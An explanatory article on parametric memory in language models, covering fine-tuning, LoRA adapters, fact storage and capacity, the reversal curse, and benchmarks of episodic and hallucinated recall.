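# Parametric Memory in Language Models: Fine-Tuning on Experience and Character Data, and Hallucinated Recall

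## Where a language model can keep a memory

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can use the prompt, which is the text it is given, and its weights (also called parameters), which are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Parametric memory is information in the weights that the model can use without having it in the prompt. Non-parametric memory is information in a file, database or index outside the model, which a program copies into the prompt when the information seems relevant.

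Most of a model's information about geography or grammar is parametric memory from pre-training, its first and largest round of training. Researchers have also tried to write more specific things into the weights, such as a fictional or historical character's life, one user's messages, or the working log of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps). They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Whether the result counts as a memory depends on what a training step writes into the weights.

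### What a training step writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, a number that soon becomes too small to handle. Practitioners therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and put a minus sign in front so that lower is better:

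L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Here L is the loss, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token after the earlier ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 words. If the model gives every word the same probability, the logarithm of that probability is about −10.4, so each word adds about 10.4 to the loss. A word with probability one half adds 0.69, and a word with probability one adds nothing.

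Take an invented event, "On 3 March Ana missed the ferry to Split." Suppose that after "ferry to" the model gives "Split" a probability of 1 per cent (the percentages are also invented). That token adds 4.6 to the loss. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes as a walk downhill in a landscape whose height is the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is that token's probability, minus one if it is the token that came next. So a step raises the score of "Split" and lowers those of "Hvar" and "Zadar" in proportion to their probabilities. After enough steps "Split" might have a probability of 90 per cent and add only 0.1 to the loss.

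Training makes one string of tokens likely to follow another. The training formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or for the day the model was trained on it. Training also changes weights that the model uses for many other sentences, so a new memory can disturb old ones.

Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning* describes it as doing "the exact same thing", but the amount of data can be far smaller. *Large Language Models* (2025) puts typical pre-training at 10^11 to 10^14 tokens, while a long diary might contain a few hundred thousand. A common variant computes the loss only on the tokens of an answer, given a question. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe full fine-tuning as changing the model's weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. For each fine-tuned version of GPT-3,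 OpenAI's 2020 model, ΔΦ contains 175 billion numbers.

### Adapters

Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid storing all of that again for every task. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The engineer picks the rank r, a small number. In GPT-3, a square matrix 12,288 wide holds about 151 million numbers; at rank 4, B and A together hold 98,304. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. Dividing by r keeps the best learning rate (the size of a training step) roughly the same at any rank, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, which tested the method at length.

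B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B. An engineer can keep the pair in a separate file and have the network add its contribution while it runs, or can add (α/r)BA to W before running the model. The adapter is removable even in the second case, because subtracting the same product restores W, and a different pair can then be added. With r = 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Thinking Machines add that one server can run many adapters at once over a single copy of the model, though an adapter's capacity is limited.

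An adapter can only be removed whole. If one is trained on a year of Ana's diary, removing it takes away the memory of the ferry along with everything else from that year. An ordinary adapter also stops changing once training ends, so Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, decline to call LoRA a memory system in itself. They ask for rules for when to write, how to combine and retrieve what has been written, and how to roll it back.

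### One event in three stores

The simplest place to keep the memory of Ana's ferry is the prompt. A person or program puts the sentence about it before the question, and the model can use it word for word through attention, which lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones. The weights don't change. The sentence is lost when the conversation ends unless a program adds it again, and each repetition takes computation. When a history grows too long for the prompt, the usual solution is to summarise the older part. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the result summarization drift. Every pass drops rare details, so an instruction that a user gave only once, on the first day, may be missing by the third summary. Ana's sentence would soon become "some travel trouble in spring", without the ferry or the date, 3 March.

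A retrieval index keeps the sentence outside the prompt, usually with a time stamp and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, a search program computes its embedding, fetches the nearest records and copies them into the prompt. The model gets the original sentence back if the search finds it. Du gives the example of a user who asks why "that" crashed, where the answer requires a log from two sessions earlier that hardly resembles the question. Similarly, a search for "Why was Ana late for the wedding?" may miss a record about a ferry.

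In the weights there is no sentence to fetch. Training has left a small shift in a great many numbers, and what comes back is a set of probabilities for the next token. If the text so far is close enough to what the model met in training, "Split" comes out on top. The three stores therefore differ most in upkeep:

| Task | Prompt | Retrieval index | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the line | Look up the record and its time stamp | Ask questions and judge the answers |
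| Correct "3 March" to "4 March" | Retype it | Edit the record, recompute its embedding, fix any summary made from it | Train again or edit selected weights, then test whether other facts moved |
| Delete | Remove the line | Delete the record and all copies and summaries of it | Retrain from a copy that never met the sentence, or attempt unlearning; with an adapter, discard the whole adapter |

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, and Du considers the technique immature. Inspecting a model's memory is also hard, because a right answer about the ferry does not show whether the model learned it or guessed it, knowing that Split is a busy port.

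### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Psychologists divide long-term human memory by what it holds. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives what you had for lunch as an example of episodic memory, the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun as semantic memory, and how to ride a bicycle as procedural memory. Ana's missed ferry is an episode, with a time and a place. That ferries run to Split is a semantic fact, and knowing how to rebook a ticket is procedural. Episodes can also be condensed into facts. In Du's example, an assistant's records show that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system condenses these corrections into a preference for day before month. The preference is easier to use than the three episodes, but it no longer shows when or how it was learned.

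Designers of AI systems have borrowed this vocabulary freely, and Han and colleagues warn against relying on it. An episode that a program retrieves is a record somebody engineered. Compressing or deleting records follows a policy somebody chose, and has no close counterpart in what the brain does during sleep.

The analogy is looser still for memory in the weights. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) summarises the usual account of the brain, in which a fast system around the hippocampus keeps episodes separate while the slower cortex gathers general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such division. It uses the same loss to store the missed ferry, the timetable and the rebooking routine in the same matrices, with no separate field for date or source. If the model retains the date, that is because "3 March" was among the training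 tokens. The training text also describes someone else's experience on the quay, so "episodic", for a model, describes the content of an answer and does not imply that the model remembers an experience.

### Hallucinated recall

Hallucinated recall, or confabulation, is a specific, confident memory that is false or that nothing in the model's training supports. Suppose a model trained on Ana's diary is asked what she did on the evening of 3 March, which the diary doesn't cover. The answer "She took a room near the harbour and rang her sister" is hallucinated recall. So is "she missed the ferry to Hvar", which garbles an event in the diary.

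Anyone can check an ordinary factual error, such as naming Split as the capital of Croatia, against public sources, but checking the harbour room requires the diary or Ana. The model's answer about the invented evening is hallucinated recall even if Ana did ring her sister, because the model had no grounds for it. If the diary itself contains a mistake and the model repeats it, the model has a false memory under the definition, but it has reproduced its training faithfully. The remedy is to correct the diary and train again.

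The model should abstain when asked about the evening, by saying that it does not know or was never told. A database can return an empty result, but a language model's output probabilities always add up to one, so some token always follows. The model can therefore abstain only by generating words such as "the diary doesn't mention it", which compete with every plausible story. Retrieval does not eliminate the problem, because a search can return a stale or irrelevant record and the model can embroider it, but the answer can at least be compared with the record. Han and colleagues list claims to remember interactions that never took place among the typical failures of memory systems, and propose measuring both the rate of false memories and the accuracy of abstention. Du considers hallucinated recall potentially worse than having no memory at all.

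### How recent surveys place parametric memory

Surveys of AI memory agree more about the drawbacks of each kind than about terminology. Wu and colleagues (April 2025) classify memory by whose information it is, how long it lasts, and whether it is stored inside or outside the model's parameters. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms: token-level memory, made of separate units that people can read and edit; parametric memory; and latent memory, held in the network's internal activity as it runs. It divides parametric memory into changes to the original weights and attachments such as adapters.

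Han and colleagues define parametric memory more broadly, including the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the tokens a model has just processed and normally disappears with the session. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only memory inside the model. It excludes the fixed weights from pre-training, even though these encode knowledge, because it focuses on mechanisms that change over time or actively store new information. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's memory as an external store beside frozen weights. A statement like "parametric memory is short-lived" can therefore be partly true under one survey's definition and false under another's.

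There is less dispute about practice. Du writes that most deployed agents keep their memory outside the weights because memory in the weights is hard to audit and delete from, and updating it takes more training for each new fact. Han and colleagues likewise rate parametric memory weakest for auditing and deletion. Hu and colleagues find in their survey that token-level memory is the most common form, and they note that a text store also works with commercial models whose weights the customer cannot modify.

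These arguments concern upkeep and don't settle which store gives better answers. Du grants that knowledge in the weights blends in more smoothly, while agents sometimes ignore the records they retrieve. Hu and colleagues accordingly recommend text for user profiles and consider the weights better suited to broad domain knowledge and consistent role-play. One of their role-play examples is Character-LLM, a 2023 project that fine-tuned models to play particular people.

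Dorovatas and colleagues object to keeping the weights entirely frozen. They argue that ever longer prompts are slow and degrade performance, and that a model that never changes cannot adapt when its users' needs shift. They propose collecting experience in an outside store and training the model on it only occasionally, to improve its general abilities rather than have it memorise the records. The record of Ana's ferry would stay in the outside store, and the weights would encode at most something general about how people miss ferries.

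## How fine-tuning stores facts, and how many fit

A model trained enough on the sentence "On 3 March Ana missed the ferry to Split" completes it every time. But a user is more likely to ask "Which town was Ana trying to reach?", and those words may never have come before "Split" in the training text. The model recalls the answer only if training has associated "Split" with something in the question.

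### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

As a model reads a text, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, at each token. Feed-forward blocks between the attention layers react to patterns in this state and add to it, rather like a lookup table. When the training program lowers the loss on "Split", it strengthens every route through the network that helped predict it, including those from "Ana", "ferry to", "3 March" and whatever the diary mentioned just before. In a single fixed text these cues always appear together, so the loss falls just as far whichever of them the model ends up using. When the training data also describes the event in other words, the cues no longer always appear together. The name is in every version, so training strengthens its route at each step, but it strengthens a route from one particular phrase only occasionally.

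Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much this matters using 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained a small model with 124 million parameters from random weights, for 540 passes over the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

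With one biography per person, the model predicted the start of each attribute in its training text more than 99 per cent of the time, but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions. A model over five times as large, with 1,350 passes over the text, also failed. Most of the few correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Changing the training text made the difference:

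| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

To find out where the model kept each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at six points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier got the employer right only about 2 per cent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost perfect. The model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta", but a question that gives only the name doesn't include those earlier details. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per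 person, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

Mixing questions into the training text can also make facts retrievable, without any rewording. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. They compare this to studying for the exam, because the model learned the facts from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies. They also found that including several biographies for some people improved the answers about everyone else.

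That last result suggests that a large pre-trained model, which has already read varied texts about many people, might need less variety for a new person than these small models did. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biographies, still treats varied wording as crucial. It also cites earlier evidence that small models trained on such data store knowledge much as large ones do.

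### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a failure that paraphrasing the training data did not fix. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order.

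When the description came first in training, the model could name the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it could give the description from the name 50.0 per cent of the time. Tested in the reverse order, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training set. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes and settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents, and extra facts in both orders, but none of these helped.

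Questions about real people gave a similar result. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and the model may have withheld private information.

The loss explains much of this, because it scores the model's prediction of each token only from the tokens before it. A sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Thirty paraphrases in the same order only train the same direction again. The model doesn't have this problem when the sentence is in the prompt, because it can attend to the whole sentence.

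Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task and Llama 0 per cent, and a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary next-token training but used every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. The backwards version left names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

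Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, doubt that such methods give the model one fact that it can use in both directions. They hid parts of each sentence and trained models to restore them. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large, an older blank-filling model, answered 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions correctly. Gemma 3 4B, which still predicted one token at a time, answered 45.0 per cent correctly. When the researchers never hid the name, both scores fell to zero. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell the step between them from steps to certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the models stored the two separately, although their test would miss a non-linear link.

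Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even when given a choice of names, the model scored near zero on reversals because it always picked names it had been trained to produce. With the entire dataset in the prompt, it scored almost perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning did better on an invented taxonomy of 110 categories with many overlapping facts, where the model beat chance on reversals. They suggest that other sentences can help the model make the reverse connection. For example, "eagles have wings" can help connect birds to eagles when the training text states their relation only as "birds include eagles". A life story also returns to the same people and places, so the reversal curse may be milder there than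 with isolated facts. Even on the taxonomy, fine-tuning did much better when the training data explicitly included the reversals and inferences.

### Rewriting the source before training

Lampinen and colleagues produced that extra data with a language model. In one prompt, they asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence. In another, they gave it the full training set along with one document and asked what followed from them together. This works because the model can reverse and combine facts in its prompt, so a developer can have it do so before training and then fine-tune on the results. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset scored nearly as well as putting everything in the prompt.

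In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Their program, EntiGraph, has a language model (here GPT-4 Turbo) list the people, places and concepts in a text, then analyze how two or three of them at a time are related in that text. For Ana's diary, one analysis might connect the ferry with the wedding, and another the wedding with her sister. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, mixing in some general text.

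The researchers tested the model on 4,609 four-choice questions without giving it the books. Its score rose from 39.49 to 56.22 per cent. Training on the original books alone lowered the score, possibly because the narrow range of text harmed the model's general English. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but each additional batch helped less, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the finding that the benefit of repeated rephrasing shrinks quickly.

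Yang and colleagues explain why new text with no new facts should help at all. Imagine a grid with one cell for every pair of entities. Training on the books fills only the cells for pairs that the books link directly. EntiGraph picks a pair, looks for a chain of links between them and writes it out, which fills further cells. After t rounds, the filled share is roughly

p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

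Here p is the share of pairs filled at the start, and the share that any chain connects determines C. Each group k of pairs has weight μ(k) and a chance a_k of being filled in a given round. Well-connected pairs fill early and the rest slowly, so progress slows and finally stops. The curve fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens. It also implies that no amount of rewriting can supply a fact that doesn't follow from the source.

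Retrieval still did better. The untrained Llama scored 60.35 per cent when it could search the books, and the trained model scored 62.60 per cent with the same search. Training on the books therefore gave about 80 per cent of the gain from retrieval, but it required a very large training set. Combined with retrieval, it added about two points.

In EntiGraph, researchers decided how to rewrite the text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead let the model devise its own ways of studying a document, then trained it on the resulting material. After studying the relevant Wikipedia pages, their 8-billion-parameter models scored 66 per cent on a subset of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They scored only 26 per cent on FinanceBench, which asks about company reports. Lin and colleagues report relative gains over plain fine-tuning of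 313 and 160 per cent, which implies that plain fine-tuning scored about 16 and 10 per cent.

SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model to write better training data for itself. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop around ordinary fine-tuning. The model generates training data, and reinforcement learning adjusts how it generates the next batch by rewarding outputs that lead to good results. Back and colleagues think the outer loop takes too much computation for many practical uses.

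They compared simpler ways of rewriting text to train adapters, using the introductions of 15 recent research papers. GPT-4.1 scored the adapters' answers to test questions from 0 to 10. An adapter for Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 on 40 question-and-answer pairs per paper, and 6.8 on a mix of the original, questions, summaries and rewrites. Scores for Qwen3-8B ranged only from 4.6 to 5.7. Training on question-and-answer pairs may have worked well partly because the test also consisted of questions.

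### Bits per parameter

One way to measure how many facts fit in the weights is to count bits. Picking one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a birth date drawn from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days takes about 16. In the invented biographies, the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun take about 48 bits in total. The city of work adds none, because the employer determines it. In a population of 100,000, a name drawn from 160 million possibilities adds about 11 bits, bringing the total to about 58 bits per person.

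In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million such people. They used each model's performance to calculate the minimum information it must contain. This was about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whether the model was deep or shallow, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Under the best conditions, the 100,000 biographies would need about 3 million parameters.

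Storing each parameter as an 8-bit number did not reduce capacity, while 4-bit numbers reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text did more harm. When the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one and the model saw each fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With a special marker in front of the useful texts, it fell only by a factor of two. This is a reason to remove small talk from someone's messages before training a model to remember them, or at least to label the parts that matter.

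These measurements come from whole models trained from random weights on tidy facts, whereas an adapter acts through a network that has already learned a great deal.

### Adapters as memory

Back and colleagues tested adapters on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. One dataset was a phone book of invented names and numbers. The other contained false statements that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is in Italy". They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of text from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

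At each rank, recall held up to a certain load and then dropped sharply. Higher ranks raised this limit, but with diminishing returns. A rank of about 4 stored the most tokens per trained parameter. Adapters on the feed-forward blocks consistently stored more than adapters on attention.

The saturated adapters may not have been full. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps of eight examples, regardless of the phone book's length. Adapters therefore saw each number fewer times when the phone book was longer, and Allen-Zhu and Li had found that the number of exposures matters a lot. Rank clearly has an effect, because high-rank adapters performed better with the same training. But longer training may change the points at which adapters saturate.

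Because low-rank adapters use their parameters efficiently, Back and colleagues also split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 adapters. With a perfect selector choosing the adapter, these did much better than a single rank-32 adapter of the same total size, which had saturated. On the research papers, a search program had to choose the adapter, and its mistakes could make the system perform worse than a single adapter for all the papers.

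On the same collection of books that Yang and colleagues used, a single adapter raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 32.0 to 42.4 per cent. Putting the full text in the prompt gave 70.2 per cent, and retrieval gave 63.8. Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best as a complement to text in the prompt, but their results are mixed. For Qwen3-8B, merging three adapters and adding the full text gave 76.3 per cent, compared with 72.9 for the text alone. For Llama, the same combination scored slightly below the text alone, and a single adapter with retrieval scored 42.4 per cent, the same as without retrieval.

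Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, asked a narrower question: can an adapter reproduce a text word for word? Psychologists distinguish a verbatim memory, which keeps the exact words, from a gist memory, which keeps the meaning. Questions about a research paper mostly test gist. Xu and colleagues trained adapters to recite passages of up to 10,000 tokens, some natural and some partly or wholly random, and phone numbers. They then fitted what they call the Parametric Memory Law:

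ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is the drop in average loss per token that the adapter achieves, r is its rank and ℓ is the length of the text. C, α and β are positive constants that depend on the model and the data, and b is an offset. Doubling the rank multiplies the first term by 2^α, and doubling the text length divides it by 2^β. When Xu and colleagues pooled passages with different shares of random tokens, the law accounted for 98.7 per cent of the variation for Llama and 98.3 per cent for Qwen. They left out runs whose final loss was 0.69 or less, so the law describes adapters that do not yet recall the text well.

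A low average loss does not guarantee recitation either. Suppose a model gives 199 tokens of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.999 each, and the remaining token 0.3. The average loss is only 0.007, yet the model may choose a wrong token at the weak spot and continue from that mistake. Xu and colleagues found such weak spots, and a higher rank often did not remove them. In one set of experiments, a single position in the text accounted for 28 per cent of first errors. In Ana's diary, the weak spot could well be "3 March", since any other date would fit the sentence.

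They describe a probability above one half as the threshold for reliable recall and call it a phase transition, but the threshold follows from simple arithmetic. Two tokens can't both have more than half the probability, so a model that picks the likeliest token will always choose one above one half. A token below one half can also be chosen if every other token is less likely. The threshold is still useful because it shows where training effort is wasted. Xu and colleagues changed the loss so that training concentrates on tokens below it. With Llama at rank 16, the average share of phone numbers recalled exactly rose from 37.8 to 70.7 per cent.

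A model can also recall its training examples exactly and still do poorly on new cases. Xu and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on 500 worked examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7. With ordinary training, it reproduced every example they checked but got only 41 per cent of new cases right.

### A life story in a rank-16 adapter

Suppose someone wants to put a life story of 750,000 words into a rank-16 adapter. The model has 32 layers of width 4,096, and the adapter covers the four attention matrices in each layer. For each matrix, A and B together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters. With four matrices in each of 32 layers, the adapter has about 16.8 million parameters. This assumes square matrices. In many recent models, two of the four are narrower, so the adapter would be smaller.

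The adapter holds at most 33.6 million bits, or 4.2 megabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and half that at 1 bit. The only firm limit is the size of the adapter file, which at 16 bits per parameter is eight times the 2-bit figure, but no experiment described here comes close to it.

Xu and colleagues' phone-number experiment gives a more conservative estimate. With their modified loss, a rank-64 adapter on one feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B recalled every number, even when trained on about 8,000. A random ten-digit number takes 33 bits, so the adapter held at least 266,000 bits in its roughly 3.5 million parameters, or 0.075 bits per parameter. It made no errors, so it might have been able to hold more. At that rate, the 16.8 million parameters here would hold about 1.3 million bits.

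The capacity the story requires depends on whether the adapter should store its facts or its exact words. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which total 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is about 0.7 bits per word, or about 500,000 bits for the story. Storing the exact words would take about 4.3 million bits if the story has a million tokens and the model's average loss on them before training is 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token.

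| | Bits | Share of the 33.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the story | 0.5 million | 1.5% |
| Cautious estimate of what the adapter holds | 1.3 million | 4% |
| Exact words of the story | 4.3 million | 13% |
| Adapter at 1 bit per parameter | 16.8 million | 50% |
| Adapter at 2 bits per parameter | 33.6 million | 100% |

The adapter can hold the story's facts even by the cautious estimate. To hold the exact words, it would have to store at least 0.26 bits per parameter, more than three times the rate shown with phone numbers. The story is also a hundred times longer than the longest passages Xu and colleagues tested, so their law can't safely be extrapolated to it.

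Several assumptions favour the adapter. The rate of 2 bits comes from full models trained from random weights, and it requires about 1,000 encounters with each fact. For a million-token story, that means roughly a billion tokens of rewritten text, twice what EntiGraph produced. The example also places the adapter on attention, where Back and colleagues found weaker memory than on the feed-forward blocks. The estimate for the facts may also be too low, because it is based on an encyclopedia, and fewer details of a private life can be guessed. If the story held five times as many bits per word, its facts would exceed the cautious estimate of the adapter's capacity, even without counting the order of events.

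## What remains of an episode after training

An adapter that can store every fact in a life story could still fail to keep its events distinct and in order. A diary records that something happened on a particular occasion, in a particular place and after other events. Someone who remembers the occasion can usually distinguish it from similar ones and reject an event that never happened. A model that answers "Split" when asked where Ana was heading has shown only that it learned a fact. To test for more than that, researchers have trained models on accounts of events and then asked about the order of those events, or about events that never happened.

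### Which passage came first?

*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) adapts a test that psychologists use on people and animals. The model gets two passages from a book and must pick the one that appears first. The roughly 36,000 pairs, with passages of 20 or 50 words, come from nine books that the models had probably not seen, because the books had only recently entered the US public domain. Without access to the books, eleven models scored between 49 and 57 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent, so common sense, such as knowing that lunch comes before dinner, helps very little.

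People do better, but not by much. Pink and colleagues recruited 155 readers who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of about a week earlier. The readers were right 64 per cent of the time on the longer passages and 56 per cent on the shorter ones. When the longer passages were more than 25,000 words apart, they were right 76 per cent of the time.

The best model scored 95 per cent when the prompt included an excerpt containing both passages, although scores fell as the excerpts grew longer. Scores with retrieval were only 55 to 67 per cent, because an ordinary search ranks passages by similarity and ignores their order in the book. Llama 3 8B scored about 90 per cent when the researchers supplied the right passages in the right order.

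To test parametric memory, Pink and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the books. They cut the text into 116 chunks of 5,000 words and labelled each with the book's title. They also mixed in 3,500 unrelated examples of instructions and answers so that the models would still follow instructions. Control models had the same training without the books. The models trained on the books predicted the test passages much better than the controls did, so they had learned something about the text. But their accuracy on the order of passages did not differ significantly from the controls' after any of the five passes through the training data. The probability they assigned to the correct answer, a finer measure, rose very slightly after one pass, but Pink and colleagues note that training on longer texts could explain this by itself.

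Pink and colleagues conclude that the weights of current models support semantic but not episodic memory, which is more than their experiment can establish. Each pass took 19 training steps, and only about six of the 192 examples in a step came from the books. Each passage appeared five times in training, always in the same words, while Allen-Zhu and Li's small models needed many more exposures, or varied wording, before they could answer questions about even simple facts. Pink and colleagues support the claim that facts survive with general knowledge benchmarks, not questions about these books, so the models may also have been unable to answer factual questions about them, such as who the murderer was.

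Splitting the text into chunks may also have hidden some of the order. If two passages fell in different chunks, only chapter headings and the plot indicated which chunk came first. In most of the dataset's pairs, however, the two passages are within 2,500 words of each other, so many pairs would have shared a chunk.

### Recalling a whole diary

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight entries. Each entry had a heading, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and up to eight lines of details, such as the time of day. The researchers fine-tuned models on all the entries as separate documents, then asked for all of a given person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none.

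The training data also included this question and its answer for 90 per cent of the diarists. The test covered diarists whose entries appeared in training only one at a time. Prato and colleagues taught the entries and the question format together because models that learned the entries first forgot them when they were then taught the format.

Success depended on the size of the model and the number of diarists. The smallest model, an OPT with 7 million parameters, improved as the number of diarists rose to 4,000 and then got worse, probably because it had run out of capacity. An OPT with 125 million parameters kept improving up to 64,000 diarists. Pythia models had to be larger than OPT models to do as well. Flan-T5 models began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest datasets. Models below the necessary scale produced a seemingly random number of entries,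 leaving some out or inventing extra ones.

Within the range tested, the models did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one. When the researchers merged each person's entries into a single document, every model did better, and all the Flan-T5 models became nearly perfect. The Flan-T5 models could clearly memorise the text but had difficulty gathering it from separate documents. Ana's diary is also a set of separate entries, so anyone preparing it for training could add documents that combine related entries.

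Prato and colleagues describe the successful models as understanding how much they know, but a model could also succeed by learning the number of Tom's entries as one more fact about Tom and stopping at that number. The order is also easier to recall than in the book test because each entry is numbered. Still, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can preserve a complete ordered set of records when the records have labels and the model has practised this kind of recall.

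### One event, several events and none

In *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) define an event by its time, place, people and content. They had a language model write a book of 200 chapters, about 100,000 tokens, with one main event per chapter. Dates, places and people recur, so a question such as "Where has this person been?" can match one event or many. Some questions match no event, and the correct response is to say so.

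They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for 30 passes over all the questions that match exactly one event, with their answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gave. A perfect score is 1.

| Events matching the question | Fine-tuned | With retrieval | Whole book in the prompt |
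|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Two | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Three to five | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Six or more | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The fine-tuned model beat both alternatives on the kind of question it was trained on but did worse on every other kind. It never correctly reported that an event was missing. Huet and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning overfits to single facts.

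Much of this pattern comes from the training data, in which every question had exactly one matching event. The model never saw an example of "no such event" and never practised giving a list. A model that always gave one correct answer and stopped would score about 0.67 when two answers are due and 0.29 when six are. The fine-tuned model scored well below the first figure and somewhat below the second, so giving only one answer explains some of the decline and wrong answers explain the rest. The model got none right when asked for a person's complete history in order, which giving only one answer would also produce. The other methods did poorly on this task too, and the best scored 18 per cent.

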